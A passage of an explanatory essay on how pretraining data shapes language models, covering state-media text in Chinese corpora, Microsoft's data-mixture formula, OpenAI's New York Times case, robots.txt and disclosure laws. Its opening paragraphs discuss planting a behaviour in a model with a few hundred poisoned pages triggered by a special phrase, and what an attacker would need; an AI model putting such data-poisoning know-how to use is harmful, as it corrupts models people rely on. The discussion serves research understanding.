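This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which the ratio of A pages to B pages set the prediction, because that ratio counts only pages that discuss the dispute. Few or no other pages contain the special phrase, which is probably why the rest of the corpus did so little to dilute the effect. The experiment gives no reason to think that 250 more pages would change the model's answer on a subject that millions of pages already discuss.

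Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, which earlier work found harder to implant. In a related test, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Someone attempting this would also have to get the documents into the corpus, past the crawler's selection and the developer's filters.

### State media in Chinese training text

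Waight, Yang and colleagues studied a much larger group of pages in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. These pages are what they call state-coordinated media in China, which consists of articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, and newspaper articles that follow government scripts.

The team compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the articles, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official sites would miss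 most of this text.

That also helps explain why *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. It counts pages on state media websites, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another corpus, FineWeb2. Taking 12% of 1.64% also gives about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and lists of sites differ, but it suggests that counting by website misses most of the copies.

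To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They used scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, or random Chinese pages from CulturaX. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons with the original. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy, while the same number of random pages left the answer unchanged.

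The comparison with unscripted news is good evidence that the scripts themselves matter. The size of the effect is less informative, because the articles were concentrated in a block late in the model's training, whereas a commercial model's training data would scatter them among trillions of other tokens. The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but this doesn't remove that difference.

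The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of CulturaX. The models had therefore probably trained on such text, though the test can't identify which copies. Newer models completed more of the phrases in a repeat of the test, which could reflect more memorisation or better prediction.

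The team then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. When a language model judged answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the figures for China were 84.0% and 88.2%. Questions from real users gave similar results. Another comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English.

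These audits don't isolate the effect of scripted articles. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, Chinese writing may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and companies may post-train their models differently in different languages. In an account for Good Authority, the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, but they argue that influence through the training data best explains all the results together. It seems reasonable to conclude that there is some influence, but the results don't establish how much of the gap between languages comes from state media.

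Little criticism of the study seems to have been published so far. A post on the blog flyingpenguin objects that the study's criterion would apply equally to official American stories in English, such as myths about George Washington. The point is fair, since English answers aren't a neutral baseline, but the pattern across countries held when Waight and colleagues used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language.

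The share of state media can be much higher in languages with less text online. Li, Haider and colleagues found that it supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. These figures include independent public broadcasters, which account for all of the 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk, so a high share doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda. They also found that when a model retrieves a country's state media while answering, its answers on territorial disputes move towards that country's claims. If an assistant searches the web, auditors can't attribute a slant in its answers to training alone.

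## Who chooses the filters and weights?

Crawlers saved copies of the scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, and filters let the copies through, so no one at an AI company had to argue for including them. But people had decided which crawl to use, what the filters should reject and how much Chinese text to include, and each of those decisions affects how many such articles a model is trained on.

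Outsiders can rarely see who makes these decisions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is an unusually full account of one case. It describes a reasoning model that has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The main stage of pretraining ran for 30 trillion tokens. The team used no text written by language models in pretraining, and no open training datasets.

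### Microsoft's formula for a good model

Before searching for a mixture, the team had to decide what a good one would achieve. It collected nearly 40 tests, each measuring how well a model predicts text that the team had kept out of training, and combined them into one number:

> target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × maths + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × other languages

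Each category's score is an average loss, measured relative to a fixed reference model, so lower is better. This is the target objective, J, from the earlier formulas. Microsoft AI says the five weights reflect its focus on code and reasoning.

Suppose a new mixture lowers the coding score by 0.01 but raises the general-knowledge score by 0.04 (invented figures), where lower scores are better. With weights of 0.5 for coding and 0.1 for general knowledge, the target changes by −0.005 + 0.004, or −0.001, so the search selects the new mixture. If the weights were swapped, the same score changes would raise the target by 0.019 and the search would reject the mixture.

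Someone also had to choose the text used for each score. The coding tests include Microsoft's own private code, and the maths and science tests include worked solutions that the company commissioned from vendors. The general knowledge tests include trivia, public forum discussions and conversations with earlier models. A source therefore gains weight if it helps a model predict code written at Microsoft. The cyclist's guide gains weight only if pages like it help a model predict text such as forum threads, and the general knowledge category counts for a tenth of the total.

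The team began using algorithms only at this point. It trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and scored them with the formula. It had hundreds of datasets, too many to vary at once, so it sorted them into about ten categories. It then alternated between adjusting the weights within a category and those of whole categories. No dataset could repeat more than eight times. Finally, the team trained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute and picked the best.

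| Source | Distinct tokens | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Maths | 0.3 trillion | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 trillion | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 trillion | 1.6% | 0.06 |

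Coding makes up half of the target and slightly more than half of the training text. Maths makes up 17.5% of the target but only 5.4% of the text, partly because there was so little maths text. If the cyclist's page passed the filters, training would draw it about a tenth as often as a typical maths page. It would draw the same guide in French about a ninth as often as the cyclist's page.

The team didn't rely on the small models' results alone. For an earlier model, it had compared a mixture heavy in science with one heavy in code. Models with 5 billion active parameters predicted new science text better after training on the science mixture. In runs with 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, the science mixture did better at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway, even on science text. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two science sources with many near copies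 and little variety, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. After that, the team paid more attention to how a mixture's results changed with scale.

For mid-training, the team set the broad proportions itself: 55% code, 35% science and maths, and 10% everything else, down from about 24% in the main stage. Experiments guided only the weights within each group.

### Cut-offs and a score for accuracy

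The formula applied only to pages that had survived earlier decisions. Microsoft's own crawler supplied about 1.2 trillion pages. Policy filters and blocklists cut these to 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. After the team removed near-copies, 73.4 billion English pages remained. It then scored the general English pages with a quality model, discarded the bottom 70% and applied rules like Gopher's. That left 4.6 billion pages, about 6% of the 73.4 billion, although some of the rest went into separate science and code collections.

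Microsoft AI doesn't explain why it set the cut-off at 70%. The quality model combines several scores, including educational value, writing quality and "factual accuracy and reliability". The last of these is the closest thing to a trust score in any of the pipelines described so far, but it applies to single pages and doesn't take into account a website's record.

The accuracy score is also calculated without checking any facts. A small language model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is calculated from those numbers. They probably capture a page's subject and tone much better than whether a particular instruction is right. A fluent guide that recommends packing bearings with sand might score nearly as well as one that recommends grease. Microsoft reports no test of how well the score tracks real accuracy and doesn't disclose its weight in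 the total.

Some choices that look technical change the weights. When the same text appears in two datasets, the team keeps it only in the one that ranks higher on a list. Because each dataset has its own sampling weight, moving a dataset up the list can change how often training draws the text. Microsoft AI warns that this can make one dataset look more or less useful after another dataset changes.

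To find well-written long articles, the team took candidate websites from magazine and reading-list aggregators and from links on social platforms. As with WebText, this meant that editors and social media users who had never thought about AI training helped decide which sites got special treatment.

### What managers decide

In its account, Microsoft doesn't say who approved the 50% for coding or the length of the run. The people who tune classifiers probably don't make decisions that commit more than 8,000 of NVIDIA's advanced chips, but that is an inference.

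The token budget limits the possible weights. With 0.3 trillion tokens of maths and at most eight passes over them, maths can supply 2.4 trillion tokens, which is 8% of a 30-trillion-token run or 16% of a 15-trillion-token run. A manager who doubles the budget therefore halves the largest share that maths can have, even if the decision had nothing to do with maths.

Company policy also rules out some data before any experiment begins. Many developers now train on text that other models have rephrased. Microsoft AI excludes such text from pretraining because it believes that a model should learn its abilities from human text instead of imitating other models, and that this makes later training more effective. The company got books and journals through deals with publishers and other providers, and it can't use a book it has no rights to, even if that book would improve benchmark scores.

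Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which follows a European disclosure form, gives a much vaguer reason for the selection, stating that Microsoft chose the data for "broad general-purpose coverage" across code, reasoning, academic, web and multilingual uses. That isn't false, but readers can't tell from it that code makes up more than half of the mixture or that general knowledge counts for a tenth of the target.

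Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024) is a rare public example of staff proposing a change to senior colleagues. It is an internal draft that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company. It lists six authors and five reviewers by username. The reviewers include "jeff" and "koray", probably the AI leaders Jeff Dean and Koray Kavukcuoglu.

A draft proposal suggested ways to improve the pretraining data for a version of Gemini dedicated to Search. One was to add back web text that had been filtered out "because of GE", which probably means Google-Extended, a setting that lets site owners refuse some uses of their pages in AI training. In one part of the data, the filter had apparently removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. The draft also suggested adding anonymised search queries to selected documents. It doesn't show that Google adopted any of this,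 but it does show that whether a filter removes half of a collection can depend on which product a team is building and which rules its managers think apply.

### Borrowed judgements

Even a company that avoids open training datasets relies on other people's choices. Microsoft processed all its text itself, yet it used outside material or tools at many points:

| Supplier | What Microsoft used | What it helped to decide |
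|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | About 300 billion saved pages | Which pages were available beyond Microsoft's own crawl |
| University of Toulouse | The UT1 blocklist | Which sites to drop as adult or piracy-related |
| Office of the US Trade Representative | Its list of notorious piracy markets | Which other sites to drop |
| DeepMind | Rules like those for Gopher | Which pages look like ordinary prose |
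| Alibaba | Two Qwen3 models | Quality scores, near-duplicates in meaning, and which programming pages were good |
| Essential AI | A scheme for grading documents | Which PDFs to favour in mid-training |

Microsoft used two Alibaba models to assess pages, though neither wrote any of the pretraining text. One produced the numbers used to calculate Microsoft's quality scores. If it represents some kinds of writing poorly, such as dialect or unusual layouts, the error could affect billions of decisions. The other evaluated programming pages, using instructions that the team had tuned against about 2,000 human labels.

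Microsoft's summary lists Common Crawl, Wikipedia and public GitHub code as publicly available datasets, which seems to contradict the claim that it used no open training datasets. The claim probably refers to collections that someone else had already filtered for training, whereas Common Crawl's archives are closer to raw material.

Developers who do use filtered collections inherit much more. For example, if the cyclist's page scored just below FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3, it is missing from that collection, and changing the collection's sampling weight can't restore it. To include the page, a developer would have to return to the larger FineWeb corpus and choose a lower cut-off.

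NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC and the Allen Institute's Olmo data are also free for others to use, so their makers' decisions can spread in the same way. If two companies train on the same filtered corpus, their models will lack the same pages, so comparing the models won't reveal the gap.

Combining many open datasets gives less independence than it seems to. Marin found billions of duplicates across its sources, as one would expect when many of the collections start from the same crawl. If a developer doesn't remove these copies, a page that several groups approved gets extra weight. All of these groups also depend on Common Crawl, which uses links to decide which addresses to visit.

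This reuse helps universities and small companies, few of which could crawl and filter the web themselves. An open dataset also lets critics inspect its cut-offs. The main danger is that later developers treat a published cut-off as settled. They have more choice if a dataset keeps low-scoring pages and publishes their scores than if it deletes those pages.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose

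The other leading American developers publish far less about their current models. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company used deduplication and "classification", which could mean a quality classifier, a content filter or both. In its data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says its crawling ran from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data.

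In a July 2026 summary that covers Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) similarly refers to a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images and audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses almost the same words. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI companies on openness, gave Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data; Google had answered that it uses "most of these industry methods". These descriptions are too general to show whether a page about bicycles counts for more or less than a news report.

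OpenAI's fullest recent account comes from its defence against copyright lawsuits. In a September brief responding to a group of book authors, OpenAI (2026) describes how it built seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. The case doesn't cover newer models. OpenAI says its core measure for evaluating pretraining is the loss on text held back from training. This text is a subset of what the company collected, so the measure depends on what the company collects. If the team gathers more code and holds back a proportional sample, the test will also contain more code.

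The brief also describes decisions that affect weights. For models after GPT-3, OpenAI looked for passages that recur in many documents, such as ones book reviewers often quote, to avoid training on them disproportionately. OpenAI used books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but none of the other five models.

OpenAI's lawyers write that the company has mechanisms to avoid repeating an excerpt until training has used all the data in "an entire training set". This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's training, which went through WebText2 about three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text in its dataset. Both can be true if "training set" means each separate collection, or if OpenAI added the mechanisms after GPT-3.

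### What the New York Times case shows about weighting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. In its third amended complaint, from June 2026, the newspaper alleges that the companies gave its content "particular emphasis" in training (The New York Times, 2026). It relies mainly on the GPT-3 paper, where OpenAI said that it sampled more often from datasets it viewed as higher quality, and reported that WebText2 had a 22% weight in training but under 4% of the tokens.

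OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it collected a "broad and diverse" range of text because it wanted a general-purpose model, and that it did not target news or any other category. It used a filtered version of Common Crawl and built more datasets from many other websites, some of which published news.

These two accounts are compatible to a large extent. WebText2's Reddit-based selection had no rule about news, but Reddit users often link to news. According to the complaint, an open re-creation of WebText2 contains 209,707 addresses from the Times, or 1.23% of the total. If the re-creation is accurate and Times articles are of average length, the newspaper's share of GPT-3's training text through this route was

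> 22% × 1.23% = 0.27%

or about 810 million of the 300 billion tokens. Had OpenAI sampled every source in proportion to its size, the figure would have been 3.8% × 1.23%, or 0.05%. The weighting therefore gave these articles nearly six times as much influence on the loss as proportional sampling would have. It did exactly the same for every other page in WebText2, including any cycling blog that Reddit users had liked.

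The evidence supports the claim that the weighting favoured many Times articles, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI set the weight because of them. OpenAI's statement about quality also refers to datasets, not publishers. A Times article in the Common Crawl portion got that portion's lower sampling rate, however good the reporting was.

WebText2 may not have been the main source of New York Times pages in GPT-3's training data. The Times counts at least 16 million distinct records of its content in Common Crawl. If about 1.4 million of them were in the filtered version, OpenAI's published epoch counts imply that GPT-3 was trained on as many Times pages from Common Crawl as from WebText2, counting repeats. The 16 million may include pages saved after OpenAI built GPT-3's dataset, and the filter removed most pages, so the split between the two sources is uncertain.

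Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, writes for a trade body of publishers that includes the Times. He argues that OpenAI's preference for pages chosen by people undermines its picture of the web as an undifferentiated mass. He is right that OpenAI favored some pages over others, but the people who chose them were Reddit users, and preferring what they linked to isn't the same as preferring professional journalism.

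PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports another allegation, which is more awkward for OpenAI. According to the publishers' brief, the company obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the paper published from 1987 to mid-2007. A company has to seek out such a collection deliberately. Obtaining it doesn't prove that OpenAI used it to pretrain a GPT model, though, and the article doesn't give a sampling weight.

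The New York Times also alleges in its complaint that Microsoft and OpenAI selected the training datasets together. It makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim the plaintiff can't yet prove. As a fallback, the newspaper argues that Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from using particular works because Microsoft controlled the supercomputer and had financial influence. Microsoft has asked the judge to reject all the newspaper's claims against it.

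The court dismissed some claims in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. All sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial, and the publishers were still waiting for one on 2 November, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September, Axios expected the judge to decide within months whether some or all of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*). The central issue is whether the copying was lawful, so a ruling might not explain why OpenAI chose its weights.

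### States and owners

Some governments and owners want to influence the corpus more directly. In September 2026 China released version 4.0 of its Internet Basic Corpus, a state-backed collection of Chinese text for training AI models. It could appeal to developers because it saves them work and probably carries less political risk than text they gather themselves. But its influence on a model depends on whether the developer uses it, how heavily they weight it, and how much other Chinese text they include.

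The evidence for the effects of Chinese state media comes from Waight and colleagues' experiments with scripted articles. Those findings make it plausible that an official corpus could have a similar effect, but they aren't evidence that this one has had any.

Governments can also influence which pages are left out. Microsoft used the US Trade Representative's piracy list to exclude sites from MAI-Thinking-1's training data, so a government office helped decide which sites were excluded. The list is meant to combat piracy, and excluding those sites is hard to compare with promoting a political message, but it shows that a state can affect a corpus without ordering the developer to do anything.

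Elon Musk, who controls the company that makes the Grok models, announced a more ambitious plan on his social network X in June 2025. He wrote that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that the company would then retrain on the result. The post is evidence of what Musk intended, but it doesn't show that any released Grok model trained on such a corpus. A change in Grok's answers could just as easily come from post-training or from instructions in its prompt.

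Rewriting on a large scale is technically possible, and DatologyAI did it for the Trinity models. Such rephrasing usually aims to make text more useful for training while keeping its content. Correcting the content, however, requires someone to decide what counts as an error. If a rewriting model changes 80 of the 90 A pages in the earlier example to B, the ratio of A to B becomes 10 to 90 and the best prediction for A falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A filter that removed the same 80 pages would lower it only to 0.5.

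If B is true, that is a large improvement. But a rewriting model trained on the original pages would probably favour A and, unless instructed otherwise, might change the ten B pages to say A instead. The next model would then train on a corpus in which no page contradicts A.

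## What can publishers, regulators and the public see or change?

The people who choose a model's data filters and sampling weights can change a source's share of training by editing a few numbers. Everyone else has less control. Site owners can affect whether a page enters the corpus, and governments can make developers describe the corpus, but neither can directly set a commercial model's sampling weights.

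| Lever | Who can use it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and server blocks | Site owners | Inclusion, on future visits |
| Removal requests | Site owners | Inclusion, if archives and developers act on them |
| Licences and paid crawling | Site owners | Inclusion |
| The EU's training summary | EU regulators | Disclosure |
| California's AB 2013 | The state of California | Disclosure |
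| Open data and code | Anyone | Disclosure, plus inclusion and weight for those who train their own model |

Changing which pages a corpus includes can still shift the weights indirectly. If a tenth of a corpus is news and half of the news disappears, proportional sampling raises every other source's share by about 5%.

### How robots.txt works

robots.txt dates from 1994. The site's owner saves a text file at the top level of the site, and a crawler reads it before fetching pages and looks for the rules addressed to its own name. The cyclist's file might contain:

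> User-agent: GPTBot
>
> Disallow: /
>
> User-agent: CCBot
>
> Disallow: /workshop/

In the first pair of lines, the cyclist asks OpenAI's training crawler to fetch nothing. In the second, the cyclist asks Common Crawl's crawler to stay out of one folder. Crawlers that the file doesn't name may fetch everything, and if there is no file, all crawlers may. The cyclist therefore has to keep adding names to cover more crawlers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a live survey by a news-industry standards body, tracks 63 crawlers. A single rule for all crawlers would be simpler, but it would also turn away search engines unless the cyclist listed exceptions.

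Crawlers don't have to obey robots.txt, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that earlier tests found the major AI crawlers generally do. A site owner can also set the server to refuse requests that carry a particular crawler's name. This stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but not one that gives a false name.

### Old copies and the demand to Common Crawl

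Neither method removes text that a crawler has already saved. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt only at the time of each crawl. If the cyclist blocks CCBot today, the guide stays in the older archives, where model developers can still find it. The Olmo team, for example, worked from 104 archives.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, objected to this in a letter of 29 April 2026, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026). The Alliance welcomed Common Crawl's commitment to respect properly written robots.txt files but questioned how it does so, since Common Crawl states only that it checks "periodically" whether a file has changed. Its main complaint was that Common Crawl had not removed old pages that some of the Alliance's members had asked it to remove more than two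 and a half years earlier. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove a publisher's pages on request, to state publicly that it can't authorise their use, and to ban AI uses in its terms. It also asked for a warning on Common Crawl's opt-out registry, a public list of sites that have asked to be left out, telling people who download the archive not to use those sites' pages for AI.

Common Crawl doesn't seem to have replied to the letter in public, as none of the posts listed on its blog up to November 2026 answers it. Its director, Rich Skrenta, also declined to comment on a similar letter from another trade body in June (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

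Skrenta (2025) wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, an earlier response to an article in *The Atlantic*, that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. That would stop someone from looking up a single page, but a developer could still get the page by downloading whole archive files and reading them from start to finish, which is how teams build training corpora.

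This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Common Crawl's lawyer told a Danish rights group in December 2024. PPC Land (2026) reports that the lawyer said about half of the group's content had already been removed. The lawyer may have meant that it was hidden from the search tools. Even if Common Crawl deleted all of the content, copies would remain in FineWeb, C4 and every private download.

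Developers may also get copies through other companies. The New York Times and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of selling scraped articles to AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

### Licences and paid crawling

A publisher can also set terms for the use of its pages. Some do this through private contracts, like the ones that supplied Microsoft's books and journals. Others add a line to robots.txt. An RSL line links to a file of machine-readable licence terms, and a Content-Signal line gives a yes or no for search, input to an AI system's answers, and training. Very few publishers seem to use RSL so far, as IPTC found it on only two of about 500 sites.

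Cloudflare began testing paid crawling in July 2025. The server can answer a crawler's request with a price and release the page once the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

A developer that pays for access to text still decides how often to train on it. Books and journals that Microsoft licensed made up 3.1% of MAI-Thinking-1's training, a share that came from the company's own search for a good data mixture.

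The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common way for sites to state their preferences, and Common Crawl is taking part. A June 2026 Techdirt article opposes the effort, arguing that limits on crawling would also hurt journalists, researchers and archives.

### Who blocks AI crawlers?

The share of sites that refuse AI crawlers depends heavily on which sites are in the sample. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) covers the largest British and American news sites. HasData, a company that sells scraping tools, compared publishers with the 10,000 most popular sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to separate reputable news sites from misinformation sites.

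| Sites | Share blocking at least one AI crawler | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 top news sites, UK and US | 79% | Tobitt |
| 3,179 reputable news sites | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| News publishers | 56.4% | HasData |
| About 500 publishers | 49.1% | IPTC |
| The 10,000 most popular sites | 10.3% | HasData |
| 493 misinformation sites | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |

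The 79% figure is from January 2026, and the figures from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues are from 2025. The other two sources are undated. The share of reputable news sites that block crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Search Engine Journal reports that 75% of the largest news sites block Common Crawl's crawler, 62% block GPTBot and 46% block Google-Extended.

Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land describes research in which publishers that blocked the crawlers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits, while AI systems cited them as often as before. Techdirt reports that more than 340 local American news sites have limited the Internet Archive's access because they fear AI scraping, so part of the public record of local news may be lost.

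### What blocking does to the mix

If accurate sites refuse crawlers more often than inaccurate ones, the corpus gets worse without any developer choosing this. More than half of the reputable sites blocked GPTBot, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose the 90 A pages in the earlier dispute are on reputable sites and the 10 B pages are on misinformation sites. If half of the A pages and 5% of the B pages become unavailable, 45 A pages and 9.5 B pages remain on average, and the best prediction for A falls from 0.90 to 0.83.

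The effect on a real corpus is probably smaller, because old archives and republished articles still supply some of the blocked text. Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, and the corpus lost 8% of its tokens. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and that of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix hardly changed. Some of the blocked text remained in copies on other sites, so the share of documents with a match of 50 word pieces to a New York Times page fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

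They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%. Scores fell on narrower tests, such as those covering facts from tables and lists, resistance to deliberately altered claims, and medicine.

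These models are small, and the first two both scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. When models have learned so little, their scores may not reflect what the missing pages would have taught them. The result is decent evidence that models of this size keep their general ability without those pages, but weaker evidence about a frontier model's knowledge of recent events or medical research.

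At least one released model family has honoured refusals retroactively. The *Apertus* team, from Swiss public institutions, identified sites that block AI crawlers and removed their pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013. This filtering removed more text from English than from other languages. Developers can therefore respect a later refusal even when the archive keeps the page, but the cyclist cannot make them do so through robots.txt alone.

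### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Companies must state the types and approximate size of the data, list large public datasets, and describe private ones. For scraped pages, they must name the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

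The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that domains are ranked by how much content was scraped from them. If a crawl covered as many domains as Common Crawl's in August 2026, the list would have about 3.3 million domains. A site with a few repair guides would probably not be on it.

The ranking also shows little about how heavily each site is weighted in training. Suppose a company scrapes 10 million tokens from each of two sites, then trains on one site's text five times and on the other's once. The two sites rank equally, although one supplies five times as many training tokens. The template doesn't cover sampling weights or quality-filter cut-offs. Its closest item to filter rules is a prose description of the measures used to remove illegal content, as a legal briefing on Mondaq explains.

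The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts, but it won't audit the content itself.

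Microsoft, Anthropic and Google have all published data summaries for recent models. Before enforcement began, Maynard, who collects such summaries, noted that the disclosures for some leading models were written in ordinary prose and didn't follow the template. It is unclear whether that has improved since August. Even a completed template can be imprecise about size. Its top band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, so a reader can't tell an 11-trillion-token corpus from one three times as large.

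### California's AB 2013

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources, the collection dates, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why. They could say they removed low-quality pages without giving the thresholds they used, and the law doesn't require them to disclose sampling weights.

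xAI, which makes Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it in early March 2026. As Jones Walker, a law firm, stresses, the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the central dispute is how strictly courts should review a law that forces companies to publish information. California calls the disclosures commercial speech, which governments have more freedom to regulate, because they help customers choose between products. Lawfare expects the answer to affect other AI transparency laws too. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

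### Open and closed projects

The public can see far more of a fully open project than either law requires of a closed one:

| | Olmo 3 and Marin | MAI-Thinking-1 | Recent Claude and Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling weights | Published in detail | Published for seven broad categories | Not published |
| Filter rules | Published as code | Described, with some cut-offs | Mentioned in general terms |
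| Training text | Available to download | Not available | Not available |

Many models are "open" only in the sense that anyone can download their parameters, which don't reveal what text the models were trained on or in what proportions. With Olmo 3 or Marin, a critic can look up a source's share of the training data, change it and train a small model to see the effect. The critic can't change the released model, but can show its developers a better mixture.

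The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last. Part of the fall may be because the team made several indicators harder and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index also covers much more than data, so a high score doesn't mean that a company publishes its data mixture.

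### Should developers publish their weights?

xAI's lawsuit makes the commercial case for secrecy. The company argues that its datasets and the way it uses them are valuable because rivals can't see them, and that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it obtained from other people.

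That reply is a stronger argument against hiding a list of sources than against hiding the weights, because the weights are a developer's own work and can take thousands of trial runs to find. But a rival would probably learn less from the weights than "roadmap" suggests, because mixtures transfer poorly between projects with different data and aims. Microsoft published its broad shares and its target formula despite the risk of helping rivals.

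Disclosure also brings legal risk. The New York Times built part of its case on a 22% weight that OpenAI had chosen to publish in 2020, so developers have a reason to publish less. Publishers can argue that they can't enforce their rights over uses they can't see. If every developer had to disclose, the candid ones would at least no longer be at a disadvantage.

Supporters of disclosure also argue that it would help users. Jacqui Irwin, the sponsor of AB 2013, said people could use the information to compare competing systems. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs to know more about systems whose makers control nearly all the information about them. A high-level summary is a poor basis for comparison, though, because two companies could list the same sources while one gives code 10% of training and the other gives it 55%, a difference that published weights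 would show.

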